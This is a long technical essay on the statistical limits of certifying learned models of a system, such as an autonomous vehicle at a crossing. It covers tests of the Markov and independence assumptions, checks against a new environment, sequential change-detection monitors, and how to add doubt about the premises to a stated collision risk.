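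Shi and colleagues applied the test to eight weeks of records from six people with type 1 diabetes. The state described each person's blood glucose, food and exercise during one hour, and the action was the insulin dose. They tested whether one hour of measurements was enough for the Markov property, then two hours, and so on. The p-values, which give the probability of a result at least as extreme if the Markov property holds, were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068 for one to four hours. The fourth was the first above their significance level of 0.01, so they stopped and concluded that the state needs four hours of history.

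The first three results are strong evidence that less than four hours of history is not enough, but the fourth does not establish that four hours is enough. At a level of 0.1, the test would have rejected four hours too. Shi and colleagues also compared policies learned with one to ten hours of history, and the policy with four hours had the best estimated value. This supports their choice of four hours for treatment, but a policy can perform well even if its model gives wrong probabilities for rare events.

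In simulated patients for whom four hours were enough by construction, the test falsely rejected about as often as its level allows. Its power grew with the number of patients, but the simulations used at least ten and the real data came from only six. A rejection also does not show which cause is responsible, since a lasting difference between patients would violate the Markov property just as the brake fault does.

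Shi and colleagues also tried a case in which no amount of history is enough. A tiger is behind one of two doors, and an agent that listens hears the correct side 70% of the time. With 50 to 200 recorded games and a significance level of 10%, the test rejected well over half the time in almost all settings. When they added the tiger's true position to the state, the test rejected about as often as its significance level allows. So the test can detect hidden state, but it sometimes failed to do so even in this small game, and it had less power with longer histories.

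### Why continuous states are harder

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that any test of conditional independence needs a further premise when the state is continuous. Let X record whether the vehicle skidded on the last approach, Y whether it skids on this one, and Z its present speed. The engineers want to test whether X and Y are independent given Z, using independent samples of (X, Y, Z). Suppose a test rejects independence with probability at most α under every distribution where independence holds. Then, whatever the sample size, it also rejects with probability at most α under every distribution where independence fails, so it is no better at detecting dependence than rejecting at random with probability α.

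No two approaches have exactly the same speed, so the engineers can only compare approaches at similar speeds. Suppose skids tend to follow skids among vehicles travelling at between 20.00 and 20.01 km/h. The last skid may matter, but it is also mathematically possible that the probabilities vary so much within this range that X and Y are independent at every exact speed and related only when those speeds are pooled. However much data the engineers collect, this second explanation remains possible over some narrower range.

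The test also fails for some violations large enough to matter. Shah and Peters show that some dependent distributions differ from every conditionally independent one by at least 1/24 in total variation, and that no test has power against these either.

Engineers can exclude wild variation on physical grounds, because nothing about a vehicle makes it behave differently at 20.001 and 20.002 km/h. This is a smoothness premise, like the one behind confidence tubes for continuous dynamics. Shah and Peters propose a test that predicts X and Y separately from Z and checks whether the errors are correlated. For large samples, its false-positive rate stays approximately at the chosen level if the predictions are accurate enough. The analyst needs knowledge of the problem to choose a suitable prediction method. The test by Shi and colleagues avoids the impossibility result in the same way, by requiring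 its predictors to improve quickly enough.

This obstacle disappears when there are finitely many states. The engineers can group the records by the exact value of Z and test whether X and Y are independent within each group. To do this, they shuffle the values of X within the group many times and check whether X and Y are more strongly related in the real data than in the shuffled data. An interval MDP has finitely many states, so its Markov property can be tested this way, though states that the vehicle rarely visits add little statistical power.

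If the engineers obtained the finite states by merging speeds, the test applies to the merged states. With enough data, it will correctly reject the Markov assumption if merging made that assumption false.

### Independence and change in a single long record

Other results concern one long record and assume little about the process that produced it. The process must be stationary, meaning that the probability of each pattern of observations is the same whenever one starts to look. This is a stronger condition than constant transition probabilities. The process must also be ergodic, so that the frequency of each pattern in a long record eventually settles at its probability, though this can happen arbitrarily slowly.

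Under these assumptions, one can test whether the observations are independent over time. *Inferring the mixing properties of an ergodic process* (Khaleghi and Lugosi, 2021) gives such a test, which also provides a new proof of an earlier result by Morvai and Weiss. The test estimates how strongly events after a gap of m steps depend on events before it, summed over all m. This sum is zero if the observations are independent. The same method can test whether the sum is below any chosen threshold, which bears directly on the premise of mixing. With probability 1, the test makes only finitely many errors as the record grows, but the engineers cannot tell whether it has already made its last error.

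Ryabko (2009), in *A criterion for hypothesis testing for stationary processes*, proves that one can also test whether a process with finitely many possible observations is Markov of order at most k, meaning that the last k observations contain everything relevant to the next. The test's probability of rejecting a true hypothesis stays within the chosen level at every sample size, and if the hypothesis is false, the test fails to reject it only finitely many times as the sample grows. Ryabko stresses that the result concerns what is possible in principle, and that finding an efficient test is a separate problem.

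The engineers have to choose the order k in advance, because no consistent test exists for the broader claim that some finite order is enough. Finite-order processes can approximate any stationary process arbitrarily closely over patterns of any given length, so a long memory and an unlimited one can look the same in every finite record.

Change over time is even harder to test for. Ryabko's book shows that, if the data before and after a change may come from any stationary ergodic processes, no consistent test can distinguish a record with one change from a record with none. Suppose the skid rate jumps on day 800 and stays high until the record ends on day 1,000. The site may have repaved the crossing, which changed the transition probabilities. Or the drain may have blocked, as it does every few thousand days, in which case the probabilities never changed and the engineers left a state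 out of the model. Comparing the two halves of the records avoids this problem only by assuming that brakings are independent, and tests of independence over time assume that the process is stationary.

| Premise tested | Does a consistent test exist? | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Observations are independent over time | yes | only finitely many errors |
| The process is Markov of order at most k | yes | false rejections at most α at any sample size, finitely many misses |
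| The process is Markov of some finite order | no | – |
| The record contains no change | no | – |
| Two processes are independent of each other | no | – |

None of the tests in the first two rows limits both kinds of error at a known sample size. *Uniform hypothesis testing for finite-valued stationary processes* (Ryabko, 2011) proves that no test of a premise against all other stationary ergodic processes can do so. For any sample size, some processes violate the premise but would probably not reveal it in a record of that length. An engineer with 1,000 days of data therefore cannot use these results to calculate the risk that the test missed a violation.

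### Independence between two processes

The last row of the table matters to engineers who want to collect data faster by using several sites with independent weather. Yao proved in *Independence Is Not Always Consistently Testable* (August 2026) that no consistent test can decide whether two such sequences are independent of each other, which settled a question that Ryabko's book had listed as open.

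Independence between two sequences can't be tested the way independence within one sequence can, because it doesn't limit how slowly frequencies settle. If a single sequence is independent over time, results such as Hoeffding's inequality limit how far its frequencies are likely to stray, so one can tell how large a deviation is suspicious. But two sequences can be independent of each other while each has a very long memory. Their frequencies may then settle arbitrarily slowly, and a chance resemblance between them can last for any length of time.

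Yao uses this to defeat any test that eventually detects every dependence. In terms of weather, the construction goes as follows:

1. Begin with two sites that share the same weather, which alternates between wet and dry every day. The sites are dependent, so there is some number of days n₁ after which the test almost certainly detects it.
2. Replace the shared weather with separate, independent weather at each site. It still alternates, but with one irregularity per cycle, and the cycles are far longer than n₁ days. During the first n₁ days, both sites probably alternate perfectly, and about half the time they are also in step. The data are then the same as before, so the test wrongly reports dependence.
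3. A longer record would expose the irregularities. Add rare days, chosen at random for each site, on which the weather follows a second alternating pattern that both sites share. These days are too rare to affect the first n₁ days, but they make the sites dependent again, so the test must detect this after some larger number of days n₂.
4. Replace the second shared pattern with independent ones as before, add a third on still rarer days, and continue without end.

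In the final construction, the sites share nothing and are independent. But the probability that the test returns "dependent" after n₁, n₂, n₃, … days approaches one half or more.

No real site has weather like this, and the construction is different for each test. But the theorem does show that the engineers must assume something about memory before data can settle the matter. Yao notes that Ryabko had already found tests for when independent sequences are Markov of a fixed order. The engineers could make that assumption, or choose sites so far apart that independent weather is meteorologically plausible.

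### Freedman's argument and directed testing

The statistician David Freedman (2009) argues more generally, in *Diagnostics Cannot Have Much Power Against General Alternatives*, that tests of a model's assumptions have little power unless the analyst can narrow down how the model might be wrong. In his argument, we cannot test independence against every kind of dependence, even if we assume that distributions are smooth. If we also assume independence, we still cannot in general test whether all observations have the same distribution or each has its own.

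The braking records illustrate the last point. Suppose details too fine for any sensor had already settled the outcome of each braking, so that its skid probability was either 0 or 1. The outcomes are then technically independent, because each is certain, but the skid probability varies from one braking to the next. Now suppose a list of 100,000 settled outcomes is drawn at random, each independently a skid with probability 0.01. Data from such a randomly drawn list have exactly the same distribution as data from a constant skid probability of 0.01, so any test of constancy at the 5% level rejects at most 5% of the time. For at least 95% of the lists, weighted by their probability, the test never rejects, although each of them violates the premise as strongly as possible.

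A safety certificate is a forecast based on a model. Freedman concludes that wrong model assumptions are a primary source of uncertainty in forecasts, and that this uncertainty is hard to resolve without external calibration.

Five years earlier, Mayo and Spanos (2004) defended testing assumptions in *Methodology in Practice*. They accept that nobody can test for every kind of violation, and propose that analysts deliberately choose which kinds to test for from three groups: the shape of the distribution, dependence between observations, and change over time.

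One example is a regression that predicts the population of the United States from 1955 to 1989 with a secret variable. The fit is almost perfect, with an R² of 0.995, but the differences between predicted and actual values do not look random. They form 18 runs of rises and falls, whereas random data would form about 23, which gives a p-value of about 0.02. Another common test also rejects randomness and suggests a particular kind of dependence between successive errors. Analysts often add that dependence to the model and test again. In this case the revised model passes but is still wrong. The retest relies on all the model's other assumptions, so it cannot detect that they fail.

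Mayo and Spanos instead plotted both variables over time and saw that both had a rising trend. They removed the trend, found that each year's value still depended on earlier ones, and built a model that includes both the trend and this dependence. The secret variable was the number of pairs of shoes owned by Spanos's grandmother, and it contributes nothing to the prediction in that model.

They also address the worry that tests of assumptions rest on assumptions that need testing too, and so on without end. They propose starting with tests that assume little, such as counting runs, and combining tests whose assumptions differ, so that one wrong assumption is unlikely to distort all the results. They acknowledge that this strategy needs further development. Switching to Bayesian or nonparametric methods would not remove the need for it, since *Statistical Model Validation* (Spanos, 2023) treats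 wrong assumptions as a problem for those methods too.

The example shows that directed tests can catch serious errors that a good fit conceals, and the engineers would be careless not to run them. But the trend in the population data is visible in 35 observations, while no plot can show a blocked drain that never occurred in 1,000 days. Mayo and Spanos's method works for violations that someone has thought of and that left a trace in the data. Many of the hazards a safety certificate should cover are rare, so Freedman's argument seems to me decisive on that point.

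Testing the premises can also affect the confidence level. If the engineers only withhold the certificate after a test rejects the premises, the chance that they issue one based on a wrong interval is still at most δ when the premises hold. If they revise the model until it passes, they need held-out data for the final interval.

### Evidence from outside the records

Ryabko advises choosing assumptions that one can reasonably expect to hold in the application. The main example is independence, because one can often tell from how the data arise whether they are independent. Engineers can also arrange the data collection so that a premise holds. If drivers brake hard on randomly chosen approaches, engineers do not need to test for confounding by unrecorded ice. Recording each randomly chosen vehicle only once keeps a lasting fault in one vehicle from making several records dependent.

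Maintenance can support other premises, since regular inspection of the drain limits how long a blockage can last. This evidence can also be wrong, for example if drivers ignore the random draw or nobody carries out the inspections, but an auditor can check for these failures without a larger sample of brakings.

| Premise | What the records can reveal | What they cannot reveal | Other evidence |
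|---|---|---|---|
| The true system is in the model class | A formula that fits no parameter value at the recorded speeds | Errors at speeds without records | The physics of braking; trials at more speeds |
| The analyst knows the possible next states | An unlisted outcome, once it occurs | An outcome too rare for the sample; after 100,000 brakings without it, its probability could still be 0.000046 at 99% confidence | Analysis of how the brakes can fail |
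| The recorded state is complete | Dependence on earlier steps, given enough consecutive records | Hidden conditions that change afresh at each step and influenced the drivers | Random choice of actions; additional sensors; interviews with drivers |
| The probabilities do not change over time | A difference between periods that the engineers thought to compare | Whether a jump is a permanent change or a rare hidden state | Maintenance logs; limits on wear |
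| The environment in use is the one that produced the data | Nothing about changes after the recording | How people will respond to the new controller | Physical limits on change; data from the deployment environment |
| Samples are independent or mix quickly | Correlation within a day, and mixing-time intervals for the recorded states | Conditions that never occurred during the recording | Random sampling of times, vehicles and sites; knowledge of how long conditions last |
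| The analyst used the data only as planned | Almost nothing | Analyses that the engineers tried and abandoned | A plan published in advance; access logs; held-out data in the keeping of an outsider |

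## Checking the model against a new environment and during operation

The engineers' records end on the day the automatic controller takes over. Suppose that on that day the crossing either stays as it was or is repaved with a more slippery surface. The records are the same either way. So if a test on these records wrongly reports a change in at most 5% of the cases where nothing changed, it detects at most 5% of the repavings, however many records there are.

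Only data from the new surface can distinguish the two cases. The engineers can collect some in a trial before the vehicle goes into service and keep checking outcomes while it is in use. Only the checks during operation can reveal changes to the crossing after the trial.

### Comparing a model with data from a new environment

Peper and colleagues propose a method for such a trial. It applies to systems that estimate positions from sensor data, such as a car that locates itself from camera images. They treat the controller and the equations of motion as known, and learn only the errors of the estimates. The method has three steps:

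1. Divide the possible positions into tiles. For each tile, count how often the system produces each possible estimate, and turn the counts into Clopper-Pearson intervals. The resulting interval MDP should contain the true system with confidence 1−α.
2. Compute the lowest success probability that the interval MDP allows, 1−β.
3. Collect data in the new environment. For each state, start from a flat prior over the probabilities of the estimates and update it with the new counts. The state's score is the posterior probability that all its true probabilities lie inside the intervals from step 1. The scores are then combined into one number, 1−γ.

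The final claim is that, with probability 1−γ, the system succeeds in the new environment with probability at least 1−β. The calculation gives 1−γ as a posterior probability for the one data set at hand, so it depends on the prior. But the theorem presents it as a probability over new data sets, like a confidence level.

For the vehicle, step 3 asks whether the skid probability at a new crossing lies between 0.0049 and 0.0151:

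| Hard brakings at the new crossing | Skids | Posterior probability of lying in the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 36% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 97% |
| 2,000 | 68 | practically 0 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 0.3% |

The last row describes a crossing much safer than the old one, but it fails the check. A low score means that the new environment differs from the model, which may or may not be dangerous.

The original 100,000 records contribute only the interval, so the new data would support the same conclusion if someone had guessed that interval. With 20 skids in 2,000 brakings, the engineers could also test directly whether the skid probability is below 0.02, and they would find a posterior probability above 99.9% that it is.

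### The waypoint experiment

Peper and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that moves across a 12-by-12-unit area towards a waypoint and must avoid barriers at two edges. The agent knows its own position but gets only a noisy estimate of the waypoint's position. The model has 576 tiles, each with 200 recorded estimates.

They then ran 1,000 trajectories in each of 14 environments. Four were the same as in training, and in the other ten a constant offset shifted the estimates.

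| Environments | Offset | Observed success rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four unshifted | 0 | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| Ten shifted | 2.45 to 3.00 | 50.5% down to 2.5% | 0 |

A threshold of 0.5 separates the two groups perfectly, but the test was easy. Peper and colleagues counted an environment as shifted only if a 99% interval for its observed success rate lay entirely below 0.58, the lower end of the range they had verified. They could not label environments with smaller offsets this way, so they left them out. At the smallest offset they kept, about half of all runs failed, so counting failures would also have revealed the shift. The experiment does not show what score an environment would get if it lowered the success rate from 100% to 80%.

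The score in the table is the median over all states, so half of the states may have a lower score, possibly much lower. The theorem applies only if every state lies inside its intervals. Because the method computes each state's posterior separately, the probability that every state does so is the product of their scores. Even if all 576 states scored 0.99, that product would be only 0.3%. To reach 95%, each state would need a score of about 0.9999. Peper and colleagues describe the lowest score as the conservative choice, but it is only an upper limit on the product.

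They chose the median because some states have little new data, which makes their scores low even when nothing has changed. But the median can miss any change that affects fewer than half of the states. If the vehicle's model covered 99 stretches of road and only the one at the crossing had become slippery, the median would hardly change.

Step 1 has a similar gap. The published algorithm divides α among the possible estimates in each state but not among the states. With α = 0.05, each state's intervals have 95% confidence, but there is no useful guarantee that the intervals of all 576 states are right at once. Dividing α by 576 as well would fix this, but it would widen the intervals. Wider intervals are more likely to contain the new environment, but they also lower the success probability that step 2 can verify. Peper and colleagues observed this trade-off in both of their case studies.

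### Counting evidence from the old environment

Engineers who have only a short trial in the new environment will want to count the old records too. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider an autonomous vehicle that has driven without failure in winter and is about to drive in summer. The winter evidence counts only with an additional premise, that the vehicle is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter. In their example, the assessor believes this with 90% probability, and also believes, with 80% probability for each season, that the chance of failure per driving scenario is at most 0.0001. Many priors fit these beliefs, and the method reports the lowest posterior confidence that any of them gives.

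After 200 summer scenarios with no failures and no winter data, the confidence that the summer failure probability is at most 0.001 was 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raised it to 89.9%. The 1,000 winter scenarios replaced about 120 summer ones, and the benefit levels off as the number of winter scenarios grows.

The 90% is a judgement based on a fall in the share of adverse scenarios from 14% in winter to 9% in summer. This fall makes the premise plausible but does not establish it, since a vehicle could perform well in rain and fail in bright sun.

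### How evidence accumulates during operation

Once the vehicle is in service, a program can check for changes with the same kind of imaginary bet that underlies a confidence sequence. Suppose the engineers want to detect a rise in the skid probability from 0.01 to 0.05. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 euro. Each skid multiplies the capital by 0.05/0.01 = 5, and each normal stop multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. As long as the skid probability is 0.01, the bets are fair, so the capital has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 euros. The engineers raise the alarm if the capital reaches that level, because the outcomes so far are then at least 100 times as probable under 0.05 as under 0.01. The 1% limit assumes that the skid probability is 0.01 on every approach, whatever happened before, so a single wet day can set off the alarm even if the yearly average has not changed.

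If the skid probability has risen to 0.05, the logarithm of the capital grows on each approach by an average of

0.05 · ln 5 + 0.95 · ln(0.95/0.99) ≈ 0.0413.

Since ln 100 ≈ 4.61, reaching evidence of 100 to 1 takes about 4.61/0.0413 ≈ 112 approaches, during which the vehicle skids 5.6 times on average. The true averages are a little higher, about 126 approaches and 6.3 skids, because the last skid usually raises the capital well past 100.

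A cleverer test would not help much. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove that any test with a false-alarm probability of at most α needs at least ln(1/α)/KL observations on average, if the observations are independent. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here is the expected growth of 0.0413. For α = 0.01, the bound is the same 112 approaches. It depends strongly on the size of the change:

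| New skid probability | Expected log-evidence per approach | Average approaches, at least | Average skids, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0039 | 1,177 | 23.5 |
| 0.034 | 0.0179 | 257 | 8.7 |
| 0.05 | 0.0413 | 112 | 5.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.4287 | 11 | 2.1 |

More skids occur before the alarm when the increase is small than when it is large. Demanding stronger evidence, at 10,000 to 1, only doubles the figures.

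The gambler can come close to these figures only by betting on the right alternative. If the gambler bets on 0.05 and the skid probability rises to 0.02, the capital tends to shrink and the alarm will probably never sound. The same happens with any new value below about 0.025. A practical monitor therefore spreads its bets over several values or adjusts them to the data.

Changes that affect only some approaches are also hard to detect. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, tested a monitor for probability forecasts and found that it took much longer to detect drift when the drift was local. If the skid probability rises to 0.05 on a tenth of approaches and stays at 0.01 on the rest, the overall probability is 0.014, and a monitor that pools all approaches needs at least 6,400 of them to detect the change. A separate monitor for the affected tenth needs about 1,100, but the engineers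 would have to know beforehand which tenth to watch.

### Changes after a long quiet period

These figures assume that the skid probability rises as soon as monitoring starts. Until it rises, the logarithm of the gambler's capital falls by about 0.025 per approach, so after 1,000 normal approaches almost nothing is left of the original euro. If the probability rises then, the gambler first has to win back the loss, and the alarm comes only after about 710 more approaches and 36 skids.

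Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove that a widely used type of monitor can have this problem, with a delay that grows in proportion to the time before the change. Their remedy is to start a new gambler before every approach. If all the gamblers share one starting euro, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays limited. If each gets a full euro, the guarantee covers the average time until a false alarm instead. For the vehicle, the approximate delays are:

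| Normal approaches before the change | One gambler | Many gamblers sharing 1 euro | Many gamblers with 1 euro each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 112 | 170 | 220 |
| 1,000 | 710 | 350 | 220 |
| 10,000 | 6,100 | 410 | 220 |

The first two methods have at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. In the last column, a false alarm is certain eventually, but the alarm threshold is 10,000 euros, so the average time until one occurs is at least 10,000 approaches. With 100 approaches a day, the engineers should expect at most one false alarm every 100 days, and each may stop work on the site.

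### What the monitor measures

The bets so far require a known normal skid probability. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) reviews conformal test martingales, which don't require one. The program scores how unusual each new observation is and ranks that score among all earlier ones. If the observations are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely, and a gambler who bets against this has at most a 1% chance of ever multiplying the starting capital by 100. If, for example, the surface becomes more slippery, unusually long stopping distances become more frequent, and the gambler can profit by betting on high ranks. The limit on false alarms holds for any score, but how quickly the monitor detects a change depends on the score.

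*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) measured, on three data sets, how long it took to detect a change in how the outcome depends on the inputs. With the chance of a false alarm limited to 1%, conformal martingales took between 115 and 192 observations on average, while a method that tracked the predictor's errors directly took between 475 and 813. Standard conformal martingales also raised alarms after harmless changes, so Prinster and colleagues developed a version that adapts to mild shifts in the inputs.

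Such a monitor can also miss a very large change. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) simulated pairs of numbers and scored each pair by how well the first number predicted the second. When both averages moved from 0 to 2, the evidence of a change exceeded 10²⁵⁵ to 1. When they moved to 20 and 10 instead, the relationship between the two numbers did not change, so the predictions were as accurate as before, the ranks stayed perfectly even, and the monitor detected nothing. For the vehicle, the two numbers could be speed and stopping distance. If vehicles start to approach the crossing much faster, a good model will correctly predict that they stop further on, and a monitor that checks only the predictions will raise no alarm while vehicles overrun the line.

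Engineers can avoid this by monitoring the harm itself. In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) test whether the risk has exceeded a set limit, without assuming anything about how the environment changes. The program needs to receive the outcome after every decision. For the vehicle, the gambler would bet against the limit of 0.02 instead of the normal value of 0.01. Detecting a rise to 0.05 then takes at least 283 approaches and 14 skids, because 0.05 is closer to 0.02 than to 0.01.

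When the system itself is updated, some evidence is available without labelled outcomes. Balachandran points out that two versions of a model can differ in accuracy only on inputs where their answers differ. If a new ice detector disagrees with the old one on 0.5% of images, its error rate is at most 0.5 percentage points higher. In Balachandran's tests, 56% of harmless updates needed no labelled outcomes. But this method only compares the new version with the old one, so it does not reveal a new surface on which both do badly.

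### When monitoring supports a safety claim

A monitor that counts skids can limit how long a problem lasts, but only after several skids have happened. Monitoring is therefore a reasonable part of the safety case if a skid at the crossing usually means a dented bumper, since the site can accept about six of those, but not if a skid is likely to kill someone.

The expected number of skids before the alarm is the same for any fleet if reports are immediate, but it grows with the fleet's size if they are daily. With daily reports, a fleet that makes 1,000 approaches a day would skid about 50 times before anyone could react, while one that makes 20 would skid about once. This is a good reason to begin with a few vehicles. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version of this by Bishop and colleagues, called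 confidence bootstrapping. It deploys vehicles in stages to contain the early risk, while safe operation gradually supports stronger predictions about a limited future period.

An alarm also has to trigger a safer action. The same paper discusses an architecture with a "doer" that drives, a "checker" that monitors it and a "fallback" that takes over. This adds the premise that the fallback works in the changed environment that caused the alarm. Handing the vehicles back to human drivers may be safe if the site still employs drivers and they can see the ice. An automatic emergency stop is a poor fallback on a slippery road because it depends on hard braking, and it is not possible for an aircraft in flight.

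Monitoring for failures helps least when a single failure would be catastrophic, because the first evidence is the event the certificate was supposed to rule out. The engineers can instead monitor harmless warning signs, such as stops less than a metre before the crossing, which are more frequent and can set off an alarm before anyone is hurt. This works only if whatever makes collisions more likely also makes these near misses more frequent, early enough for the engineers to act. Tyre wear probably gives that early warning, but a brake line that bursts suddenly does not.

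## Adding doubt about the premises to the stated risk

After all the tests, trials and inspections, the engineers will still have some doubt about the premises. Neither δ nor β includes this doubt, because the theorem behind the certificate assumes every premise is true. To state the total risk, the engineers have to add a third figure for it.

### The three terms

Suppose a certificate limits the chance that a vehicle has a collision in its first year of service to β. If a collision happens in that year, one of these must be true:

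- Some premise is false.
- Every premise holds, but the data were misleading and the learned set does not contain the true transition probabilities.
- Every premise holds and the set contains the true probabilities, so the collision is part of the risk that the certificate allows.

Let d be the probability that some premise is false. The theorem limits the probability of misleading data to δ, and the probability of a collision in the third case to β. Therefore

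P(collision) ≤ d + δ + β.

With β = 0.0001, δ = 0.000001 and d = 0.02, the bound is about 0.0201, or about 200 times β. This assumes that a false premise always leads to a collision. If it does so only with probability h, the first term becomes d · h. With h = 0.1, that term is 0.002, still twenty times β.

| d | h | δ | β | Bound on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0301 |
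| 0.02 | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0201 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.000000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0201 |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0021 |
| 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |

Lowering δ from 0.01 to 0.000001 reduces the total by a third. By Hoeffding's formula, lowering δ by another factor of 1,000 at the same interval width takes about 48% more data but reduces the total by only about 0.000001. The engineers could use the extra data to narrow the intervals instead, but the total in the second row would still be 0.02 even if β were 0. Once δ is well below d · h, collecting more data of the same kind barely reduces the total.

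A false premise also affects every vehicle certified by the same argument. With 1,000 such vehicles, the operator should expect at most 0.1 collisions a year if the premises hold, but 100 if a premise is false and each vehicle then has a one-in-ten chance of a collision. The overall average of about two a year is far from both figures.

### Reading δ as a degree of belief

The sum combines two kinds of probability. The figure d is how strongly someone doubts the premises at this particular site, while δ is an upper bound on an error rate over all possible data collections.

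Before the engineers collect any data, they can add their doubt about the premises to the stated risk, δ. The theorem holds whatever the true skid probability is, so anyone who accepts the premises should assign a probability of at most δ to a miss.

The data can change that probability, but Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999) show in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* that the posterior probability expected before an experiment equals the prior probability. The posterior probability of a miss therefore averages at most δ over the possible data sets. If δ is 0.000001, the chance of getting data that raise the probability of a miss to 0.0001 or more is at most 1%.

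Certifying only the controllers that pass can raise it too, as in the example with 1,000 candidates. So to use δ itself after seeing the data, the engineers need either a prior or a good argument that nothing they know makes this data set more likely than usual to be misleading.

When δ is very small, the distinction has little effect on the total. If δ is 10⁻⁶, even a miss probability of 1,000 times δ would be only 0.001, a twentieth of the doubt about the premises. At δ = 0.01, the distinction could matter as much as that doubt.

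### When an argument is less certain than its conclusion

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make the general argument for catastrophic risks. A report that calculates the probability of a catastrophe X really gives the probability of X on the condition that its argument A is sound. The probability a reader needs is

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

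In one example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed, the total probability is just over one in a million, and the report's figure contributes almost nothing to it.

One of their cases is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States. Some people feared that it might produce strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into strange matter. A 1999 analysis argued that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space, and that if those collisions produced dangerous strangelets, the strangelets would have destroyed stars. It used the observed rate of supernovae to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. The argument needed about 30 steps. If each step had only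 a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument after the collider had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. Their corrected bound was below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw was harmless in this case. But a flawed model of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had serious consequences. The designers had left out a reaction of lithium-7 and predicted 4 to 8 megatons. The explosion released 15, and the fallout killed a fisherman.

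Ord and colleagues use retractions of biomedical papers to estimate how often scientific arguments are flawed. The raw retraction rate is 0.0063%, but the rate estimated with a statistical model is 0.1% to 1% if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a lower limit, because many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, and a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in roughly 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying.

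These rates make a d of one in a million implausible, but they come from work very unlike a safety certificate, so the engineers cannot use them to determine whether d is 0.2% or 5%. Errors have also occurred in the verification of learned models, including the same gap in six proofs and a program that failed to divide δ properly. The engineers should therefore include in d the chance of mistakes in the proof and the software.

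Stated risks can be absurdly small when they leave out doubt about the premises. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. No one can be that sure of the physics behind that figure.

### How often error bars have been too narrow

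Physicists have reported error bars for well over a century, so one can check how often these were too narrow. In 1986, Henrion and Fischhoff did this for physical constants by counting how often a new measurement differed from an old one by more than 2.3 times the old one's reported standard deviation. If the old error bars are right, this should happen about 2% of the time when the new measurement has no error, and about 4% of the time when it is 1.8 times as precise as the old one. According to Hammitt and Shlyakhter's summary of the results, it happened between about 10% and 40% of the time.

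The recommended values for the speed of light show how long such an error can last. CCSP's *Cognitive Challenges in Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft from the US climate science programme, notes that the error bars on these values excluded today's value for about 25 years in the early 20th century. The bars covered one standard deviation, so a single miss would have meant little, but repeated misses over 25 years suggest that the successive values shared an error.

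Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. For each pair of measurements of the same quantity, Bailey divided the difference by the pair's combined standard uncertainty:

| Field | Differ by more than 2 | Differ by more than 5 | Limit that contains 95% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected for normal errors | 4.6% | 0.00006% | 2.0 |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% | 3.5 |
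| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 3.7 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 4.0 |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% | 7.2 |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 9.0 |

For physical constants, the range has to extend to 7.2 standard uncertainties to contain 95% of the differences. An analyst who assumed a normal distribution would have quoted a δ of less than one in a trillion for that range, although 5% of the differences fell outside it.

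The row for constants covers only seven quantities. The study also compares measurements with each other rather than with a later accepted value, so it may understate the errors, because laboratories can share the same mistake. The percentages do not carry over to learned world models, but the causes of the errors are familiar. Bailey explains that more data cannot remove an error in the measurement model. In 1996, a German laboratory's value for the gravitational constant was 50 standard deviations from the accepted one, and it took eight years to trace the discrepancy to a plausible but wrong assumption about one component.

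### Is the figure for doubt arbitrary?

The 2% is a judgement, and another engineer might choose 0.2% or 10%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds to this kind of objection by pointing out that risk managers regularly have to use imprecise and contested expert probabilities, and that they have no alternative when a decision is unavoidable. Leaving the term out sets it to zero, which is harder to defend than 2%.

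Past errors can sometimes provide a figure for this doubt. Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, proposed using statistics on past errors to allow for unsuspected errors in new estimates. Hammitt and Shlyakhter report that, in such a model, the chance of an error beyond two stated standard deviations is about 25% for physical measurements and almost 50% for projections of population and energy use, instead of the usual 5%. The engineers would need a comparable record of errors in certificates like their own.

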